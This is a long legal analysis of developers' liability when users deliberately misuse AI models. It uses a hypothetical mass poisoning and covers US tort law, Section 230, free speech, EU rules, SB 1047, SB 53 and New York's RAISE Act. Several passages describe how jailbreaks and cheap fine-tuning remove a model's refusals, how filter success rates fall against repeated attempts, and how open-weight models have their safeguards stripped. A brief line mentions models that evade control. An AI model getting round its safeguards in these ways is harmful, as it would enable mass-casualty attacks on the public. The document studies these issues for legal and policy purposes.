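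The consumer expectations test suits a poisoning badly because the consumer is the attacker, and the model did what he hoped. A court could ask instead what the public expects, but anyone who follows the news knows that people jailbreak chatbots, so the developer would argue that nobody expects perfect refusals. California's Supreme Court also restricts the test to dangers that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and few jurors know how many attacks a filter ought to withstand. The families would have a better chance if the safeguards had failed very easily, for instance if the attacker got instructions for a nerve agent just by saying he was writing a novel.

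The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. In many states, plaintiffs relying on it must propose a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, lists this requirement among the main limits on chatbot suits. In California, however, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) requires the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help the families considerably, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence on how well its safeguards work.

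### What would the safer model look like?

The most obvious alternative design is a model that refuses harmful requests more reliably. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic added filters that screen both the user's requests and the model's answers. In an automated test, the filters cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. A developer that released a model without comparable safeguards would struggle to argue that no safer design was feasible.

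The families must also show that the filters would have stopped this attacker, who could try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeded would be

1 − 0.956²⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again and one that works may keep working. But the calculation shows why a filter's success rate on single prompts is a poor measure of how well it stops an attacker who keeps trying, and why plaintiffs would also ask for monitoring.

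A monitoring system looks for patterns across a user's conversations, and the company can then close the account or call the police. It could catch what a filter misses, because a question that is harmless alone, such as when a campus is busy, may be part of a dangerous pattern. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the state authorities, ChatGPT told the Florida State gunman when and where he would find the most people on campus, and which gun and ammunition to use.

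The difficulty with monitoring is false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning attacks, and that a monitor flags 90 of them and one in every 10,000 innocent users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. A court could reasonably expect the company to have someone read the flagged conversations, but hardly to call the police about each one.

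Identity checks make a suspension harder to evade. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account, which a check might have prevented, although a criminal with a stolen identity could still pass one. The checks would also take some privacy from every user and exclude people without documents, so the proposal would be stronger if it covered only the most dangerous capabilities.

A more drastic alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. Only this one of the four alternatives could protect an open-weight model after its release. But the models were small by current standards and could still use dangerous information if a user supplied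 it. Filtering could also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

Plaintiffs can make any alternative look more feasible by showing that the developer already uses it elsewhere. The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Families of poisoning victims could make the same argument if a developer applied a filter to biological weapons but not chemical ones. Alleging a specific omission like this would probably work better than complaining generally that the model was too easy to fool.

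### Warnings to the wrong people

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The plaintiff has to show that the missing warning caused the injury, which means showing that someone would have heeded it. The *Garcia* claim survived because the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

Warnings do little against deliberate misuse. A notice that a model can help make poisons would only encourage someone who wants to poison a crowd, and the victims would never see it and could do nothing if they did. A disclaimer also cannot easily protect the developer from the victims' claims. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in which ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI because no reasonable reader would have taken its output as fact. A warning to a poisoner, by contrast,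 does not make the poison less harmful.

A claim might still succeed if a warning would have reached someone able to intervene. The families could argue that the software company would have left a certain filter on if the developer had told it what the developer already knew, that the model became far more dangerous without that filter.

### Misuse and alteration

A manufacturer is generally not responsible for misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen, and OpenAI relies on that limit in *Raine*. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to the boy's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and cited terms that forbid users from bypassing its safeguards.

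A developer's ban on bypassing safeguards may hurt its defense as much as it helps, because the ban is evidence that the developer expected users to try. Paying experts to try to jailbreak a model before release is similar evidence, though the developer could still argue that an attack that followed a jailbreak was unforeseeable.

A related defence applies when someone substantially altered the product after it left the manufacturer's control. A jailbreak that uses only words doesn't qualify, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, does change them. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20. The defence is weak in a case like that, because they used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and OpenAI could have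 screened the examples or tested the result on its servers.

The alteration defense is much stronger when an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model at home. States differ on whether it matters that the alteration was foreseeable. New York's rule on removed safety guards protects the manufacturer from a design claim even if the removal was foreseeable. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a teenage worker injured by a meat grinder, the state's highest court held that the manufacturer may still have to warn users against removing the guard. Such a warning might persuade an employer to keep the guard in place, but it would not stop a terrorist who removes a model's refusals on purpose. In states that excuse only unforeseeable alterations, the families would have a better argument, since it is well known that people strip refusals from open-weight models. They might argue that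 the original defect was the decision to release dangerous knowledge behind a safeguard that anyone could remove.

### Section 230

Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for other people's posts, can protect social media companies even in lawsuits over mass murder. After a gunman killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, victims' families argued that social media algorithms were defective products that had helped radicalise him. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court held that recommending other people's posts was protected editorial work. Quinn Emanuel notes that a federal appeals court had taken a different view of TikTok's algorithm the year before.

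A model's answer is harder to attribute to someone else, because the model composes it. A Section 230 defence would be more plausible if the model had only quoted a web page that someone else wrote. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* notes that in 2023 Justice Gorsuch suggested that the statute may not cover output a model composes, and that Sam Altman appeared to distance his industry from relying on it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that the *Garcia* court did not address Section 230.

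Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a company's own design choices. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. In March 2026, a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube over features that allegedly addicted a young user, and a judge later let the verdict stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Overall, Section 230 seems to offer AI developers only weak protection.

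### The First Amendment and the murder manual

Free speech is the more serious obstacle. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce, and that this protection would defeat most tort claims unless the output met the Supreme Court's strict test for incitement. That test, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), requires that the speaker intend to produce imminent lawless action and be likely to succeed. The *Garcia* court accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech.

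The closest precedent concerns a book. On the night of 3 March 1993, James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in a house in Silver Spring, Maryland. Trevor held about $2 million from a settlement over a medical accident that had left him quadriplegic. His father, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry in order to inherit the money.

Perry had bought *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* by mail order from Paladin Enterprises, a small publisher in Colorado. The book recommended a particular rifle, explained how to fit a silencer and drill out the serial number, and advised shooting the victim in the head from a few feet away. Perry followed these instructions, then scattered parts of the gun along a road, as the book also advised.

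The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a ruling on free speech before trial, Paladin accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and commit murders for hire. The trial judge ruled in its favour in 1996 because the book did not incite imminent violence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects people who advocate lawbreaking in the abstract, and that detailed instructions intended to help a murderer are closer to aiding the crime than to arguing for it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Paladin settled in 1999, shortly before trial. It agreed to stop selling the book and reportedly paid the families several million dollars.

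*Rice* establishes that instructions are not immune from liability merely because they consist of words. It is of limited help to the families of poisoning victims, because much of the decision rests on Paladin's admitted intent. The court cautioned that the First Amendment may bar liability where a publisher merely knew, or could foresee, that someone might misuse its information. Otherwise the author of a chemistry textbook would be at risk. A developer that trains its model to refuse poisoners has nearly the opposite intent from Paladin's. The precedent fits the seller of a model such as WormGPT, who offered it on hacking forums in 2023 and advertised it for criminal use.

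If a mainstream developer raises a free-speech defence, the families' best response may be to attack features of the product other than its words. For example, they could claim that the company should have kept a banned user out, which wouldn't require a court to punish any idea. If they claimed that the model should have refused, they would be asking the court more directly to punish an idea, although they could reply that no human chose to say what the model told the attacker.

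### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly includes software in its definition of a product, whether the customer installs it or reaches it over the internet. Claimants do not have to prove fault. Member states could previously cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items at as little as €70 million, but the new directive removes that option.

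The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not business losses. Its preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A European developer could therefore argue that the harm came from ideas, a claim that *Garcia* left open in Florida. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption may protect a hobbyist who publishes a model, but a large company would find it harder to use.

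A victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes. Once a victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. In the poisoning case, disclosure would probably help the families more than the presumptions would, because the developer's logs could show what answers the attacker got from the model and how often it had refused him.

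The rule on third parties differs most sharply from American law. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, that act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is rather like a jailbreak. In an American court, a developer could still argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause.

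But the families would first have to prove a defect. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, that use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. This would hardly cover mass murder, so the families would do better to argue that the missing safeguard is a security flaw, or to show that the model breached a safety rule meant to prevent this danger. Such a breach would also create a presumption of defect. Anyone else who substantially modified the model before putting it on the market would count as its manufacturer.

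The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* traces to a recent correction of the text. Models already on sale remain under the older rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* counted draft bills in only about a third of the 27 countries. In a country that misses the deadline, victims would have to rely on existing law, because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

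A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Businesses could have used these rules as well as individuals, so the rules might have helped a factory that lost production to an AI-assisted cyberattack, a loss the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The factory would still have had to prove that the output led to the attack, because the presumption would not have covered that link.

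## What did California's SB 1047 demand, and what survived into law?

The bombing cases had left judges to decide whether a company must take care to stop strangers from using its product for mass murder. In 2024, California's legislature tried to settle that question by statute for AI. Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including harm that users caused deliberately. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California and New York have since enacted laws that reuse much of the bill but omit the duty of reasonable care.

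### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation. Start-ups and universities would rarely have spent close to that much on training a model.

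The bill also addressed who would be responsible for a model that someone else had altered. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them. A laboratory that spent $40 million on computing to retrain an open-weight model, for example, would have been responsible for the result. Below that level, as when a student altered a model over a weekend, the evident aim was to keep the original developer responsible, as it was for unmodified copies and copies connected to other software.

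The final wording didn't quite achieve this. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative model only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, which researchers have done for less than a dollar. It looks like a drafting error, because other provisions required developers to test for unsafe modifications, and a court might well have interpreted the definition more broadly.

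Some of the developer's duties, such as being able to shut down a model and reporting safety incidents, covered only the copies it controlled. The duty of care also covered copies outside its control, which is a large part of why the bill alarmed companies that publish open-weight models.

### What counted as a critical harm

The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
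- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime requiring at least gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

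The limited-oversight provision mainly addressed AI systems that go wrong by themselves, though it could also have applied to an AI agent released by a criminal. The bill didn't define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether, say, twenty deaths were enough.

A covered model, or a derivative of one, had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The bill didn't define this phrase either, but it clearly covers more than a model carrying out an attack itself. Suppose the man in the poisoning case could make only a weak, impure agent until the model diagnosed his mistake, and he couldn't have found the diagnosis anywhere else. The model would then have materially enabled the four hundred deaths, even though he bought the chemicals and released the poison himself. If the model had only summarised a method from a textbook found in any public library, the deaths would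 fall outside the definition, because the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources.

Real cases would probably fall between the two. The facts an attacker needs may all be public but scattered across two hundred technical papers he could neither find nor understand. A developer would argue that every fact was public, and the state would reply that an ordinary person could not reasonably have accessed the assembled method. Finding and assembling information is much of what a model does for a novice, so lawyers would have fought hard over this exclusion.

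Another exclusion protected the developer when someone combined its model with other software and the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to do harm. It would have applied if the poisoner had a program for spreading the agent through a ventilation system and used the model only to translate the program's menus. But the definition included harm from a developer's storage of a model, so it would have covered an attack with a stolen model, which product liability probably does not.

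### Reasonable care

Under SB 1047, a developer would have been liable for a critical harm only if the state proved that the developer had broken one of its duties. Many of those duties required reasonable care.

Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and make sure it could shut the model down. It also had to publish and follow a safety and security protocol setting out its tests and precautions. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards and to ensure that people could trace resulting harms back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Outside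 auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

The bill named four considerations, none of them conclusive, for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how closely it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated risks. A developer that matched its competitors could still have been careless, as the tug owners were when they all sailed without radios. Developers would have had less incentive to avoid looking for risks, because failing to look would have counted against them under the last consideration.

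### Who could sue, and for how much

Only California's Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking its safety duties. For any violation, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order, for instance to stop a release before anyone was hurt. But the penalties tied to training costs would have applied only from 2026, and only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A breach that led to a single death could have brought a penalty, because the harm did not have to be a critical one.

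The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a $100 million training run, the figures are:

- First violation: 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million, which is 2% of a $500 million harm
- Later violation: 0.30 × $100 million = $30 million, which is 6% of a $500 million harm

The penalty for a first violation would have matched a $500 million harm only if the training run had cost $5 billion.

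A penalty of this size gives a company little reason to buy expensive safeguards. If a developer went without the $20 million screening system described earlier, leaving a 1% yearly chance of an attack, its expected penalty would have been at most 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 a year. The Attorney General could also have claimed damages, including punitive damages, which courts award beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant. Damages were the more serious threat, although the bill did not specify whose losses the state could claim for.

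Two provisions dealt with evasion of liability. One voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. The other let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

SB 1047 gave victims no new right to sue, but it expressly preserved every right and remedy under existing law, so the families in the poisoning case could still have brought negligence or product liability claims. The bill might even have helped them. The Oklahoma City plaintiffs lost largely because the manufacturer had no duty to guard against bombers, but families suing in California could have cited a law that required developers to guard against this kind of attack. Judges would not have had to adopt that duty in private suits, but a developer would have found it hard to call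 the danger unforeseeable after the legislature had addressed it in a statute.

### How the drafts changed

The bill was much stricter at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the version of 20 March, which centred on whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that it could enable mass-casualty weapons or comparable harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without it. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have such a capability or come close to one, and certify this under penalty of perjury. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Developers that could not rule one out had to put safeguards in place, and could not start training if an unreasonable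 risk remained.

That draft based a developer's obligations on what a model might be able to do. By the summer, the drafters had rebuilt the bill around critical harm, and it required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm. This change made safeguards matter much more. If a model could produce instructions for making a nerve agent but its safeguards reliably blocked them, it would still have had a hazardous capability, but its developer might have been able to show that the risk of critical harm was low.

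In August, amendments to the bill replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The earlier standard required developers to vouch for a result, and no body of case law explained how certain they had to be. Reasonable care concerns a developer's conduct, and courts have applied it to railways, doctors and barge owners for generations. If an ingenious attacker had beaten a developer's careful safeguards, the developer might have violated the earlier standard but probably not the later one. The change brought the bill close to ordinary negligence.

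Other amendments reduced the penalties for violations. The March draft based them on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, while the final bill counted only the cost of computing. The final bill also limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, a limit the March draft had clearly applied only to several other remedies. It dropped the threat of perjury charges and the new agency that would have received developers' certifications. Anthropic had asked for changes along these lines in July, arguing that the state should rely mainly on deterrence after harm and less on prescribing precautions in advance. In August it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

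### The case for and against

Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the bill required little. At a summit in Seoul that May, the leading companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks and test their models for severe risks. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, and victims can sue only after people have died. The bill would have turned the promises into duties that the state could enforce before an attack.

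Many opponents objected to regulating models at all. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate applications instead. The comparison holds for most uses of AI, but it works less well when an attacker asks a model directly for help making a weapon, because there is no separate application to regulate.

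The objection from open-weight developers had more force. Nobody can recall a published model, so a developer that owed care for altered copies could meet that duty only before release, by predicting everything people might later do to the model. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that companies would publish less and that academic researchers who depend on open models would suffer. Supporters could accept that prediction and still defend the bill, because they wanted developers to hesitate before publishing a model that would help a novice kill thousands of people once someone had removed its refusals.

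The two sides also disagreed about how much the bill changed the law. Its defenders often said that SB 1047 just spelled out the reasonable care developers already owed under tort law. If that were entirely true, the bill would have added little deterrence beyond its audits and modest penalties. But the bombing cases leave real doubt about whether a developer has any duty to prevent users' crimes, and SB 1047 would have removed much of that doubt in suits by the state. It would not have made "unreasonable risk" any easier to measure, so critics had a point when they complained that a developer could not know in advance whether it was complying.

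Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compares developing frontier AI to keeping a tiger, criticised the bill from the other direction because it lacked strict liability. He argues more generally that negligence cases tend to focus on whether the defendant omitted a specific precaution, and seldom on whether it should have undertaken the activity at all. After a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth making. If nobody yet knows how to make a model safe, a developer could take every known precaution, release a dangerous model and owe nothing. SB 1047 partly met this concern by banning any release that posed an unreasonable risk, but the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Strict liability would have removed that burden, even when an attacker had got past excellent safeguards.

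Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to News From The States, he argued that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and might curtail innovation, and that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous". He also warned that rules aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom's point about small models has some merit, because developers keep getting more out of less computing. But it is an odd reason to reject the bill, since regulating only large models is still safer than regulating none, unless the false sense of security does real damage. His complaint that the bill covered even basic functions seems weaker for misuse, because an attacker can ask for a nerve agent through a homework helper as easily as through a laboratory tool if both run on the same model. The law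 Newsom signed exactly a year later also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report stressed evidence and a balance between benefits and risks. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a narrower bill to match the report. He announced the new provisions in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* in July 2025, and Newsom signed them into law on 29 September.

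The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining, among other things, how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, when it considers a model dangerous and what it does about the danger. The developer must follow its framework, publish the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and make no misleading statements about any of this.

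SB 53 imposes no general duty to take reasonable care and doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model. A developer chooses its own precautions, and breaks the law only if it misdescribes them, fails to follow them or fails to make a required disclosure. If the developer in the poisoning case had published a weak framework, followed it exactly and reported the attack on time, it would owe the state nothing under the law. If it had ignored its framework, it would owe at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a $500 million harm. Smaller developers of frontier models have some duties under the law but don't face its penalties.

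SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This definition covers less misuse than SB 1047's did. SB 1047 would have covered a hacker who shut down a power grid by following a model's precise instructions, if the damage reached $500 million. SB 53's definition excludes the same attack, however large the damage, because a human directed it, so a developer's framework need not address that danger.

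Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and kept assessments of models used only inside a company out of public view.

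### The RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature came closer to enacting SB 1047's central idea. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that it passed in June 2025 required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards and barred them from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention.

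Under this version, a harm inflicted by a person counted as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence", and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. An earlier print from the New York State Senate had required only that the developer make the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

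The difference could have decided the poisoning case. Help that turned a failed batch into a working poison clearly made the attack easier. But if only a hundred of a service's hundred million users are planning attacks, the developer could argue that a massacre was a possible consequence of releasing the model, but not a probable one. The bombing defendants won with a similar argument. The state would have replied that, with so many users, an attack by one of them was quite likely, even though any given user was almost certainly harmless.

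No court will settle this, because the final law omits the test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and a sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that replaced much of it. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, and the sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), presented it as a victory over millions of dollars of lobbying. But in her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

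The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its duty to publish and follow a framework. It drops the safeguard requirement and the ban on risky deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. New York kept some stricter features. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. Like the version passed in June, the law expressly lets a developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm.

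| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm threshold** | Mass casualties, or $500 million for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| **Substantive safety duty** | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Follow the developer's own framework | Appropriate safeguards; no deployment at unreasonable risk | Follow the developer's own framework |
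| **Private right to sue for victims** | None | None | None | None |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2025; penalties for harm from 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

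### Published frameworks as evidence of negligence

The enacted laws may affect private lawsuits more than lawsuits by the state. Like SB 1047, both preserve all existing rights and remedies, so victims can still sue for negligence. Victims now also have documents in which each large developer explains the dangers it expects and what it does about them.

Suppose the developer's framework promised that an employee would review any account flagged for chemical weapons within a day, but nobody reviewed the poisoner's flagged account for ten days. The families could use the framework to show that the developer had foreseen this kind of attack and considered a one-day review practical. They could also compare it with other developers' frameworks. If four competitors suspended such accounts automatically, the developer would struggle to argue that suspension was too expensive.

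Courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what care was reasonable, but they rarely treat those rules as the legal standard. If they did, a cautious company would face more liability than a careless one that had promised nothing. New York courts are especially wary of basing liability on internal rules that demand more than ordinary care. The families could respond that a frontier AI framework is more than an internal rule, because a statute requires the developer to follow it.

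SB 53 may give California victims a further argument. A California court can presume negligence when a defendant broke a law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. A developer would argue that SB 53 exists to inform the public, and that lawmakers left its enforcement to the Attorney General alone. The statute's findings support both sides. They declare the Legislature's intent "to create more transparency", but add that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. They also describe publishing frameworks as an industry best practice. No court seems to have decided whether violating a framework creates this presumption.

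Changes to a framework could also help the families. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it dropped the one-day review in March to save money and the attack came in June, its explanation could be the families' best evidence. Improvements made after the attack would help the families less, because American courts generally don't accept later precautions as proof of earlier carelessness. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in the published version, but SB 53 requires it to keep the full text for five years, and the families could ask a court to order its disclosure.

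Frameworks can also protect developers. A developer that followed a detailed, well-regarded framework has good evidence of reasonable care, though a jury could still find the framework inadequate. Lawyers have a reason to advise companies to promise less and write vaguely, since a vague promise is hard to break. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten topics but sets no minimum level of protection for any of them. New York's version requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", which may help a little. The families must still persuade the court that the developer owed them a duty, which a framework alone cannot establish.

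### Enforcement so far

California took its first major action against a frontier developer in the autumn of 2026. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. His department had opened a formal investigation in August into what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after the platform where developers share AI models. Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November, and the state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

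The allegation that OpenAI misled the public resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but companies that deceive the public can also face claims under California's older consumer-protection laws. SB 53 would have limited force on its own because the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation. The allegations concern OpenAI's development and testing, so the case may not clarify much about what a developer owes to people attacked by a user.

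Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. These summaries will provide some of the information needed to judge the law. New York cannot penalise anyone under its RAISE Act until that law takes effect, also in January 2027.

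## Would the bills now proposed widen developers' liability or limit it?

Most of the proposed bills would widen developers' liability. Several of these deal with AI agents that do damage nobody told them to do, so they would offer little to victims of deliberate misuse, such as a mass poisoning. Two bills, one in Illinois and one in Congress, would limit liability, and both have stalled. None of the bills has become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

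### Illinois's shield for the largest disasters

Senator Bill Cunningham filed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. It covers critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, commits what would be a crime.

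A developer would owe nothing for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on its tests. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so families who could prove only negligence, or ordinary carelessness, would recover nothing from a developer that had published both documents.

The liability shield clearly covers deliberate misuse, since it applies to chemical weapons, which are rarely made by accident. It would not cover an attack in which a hacker directed a model to shut down a power grid, because a human controlled the attack and used none of the listed weapons. Ordinary tort law would govern the victims' claims.

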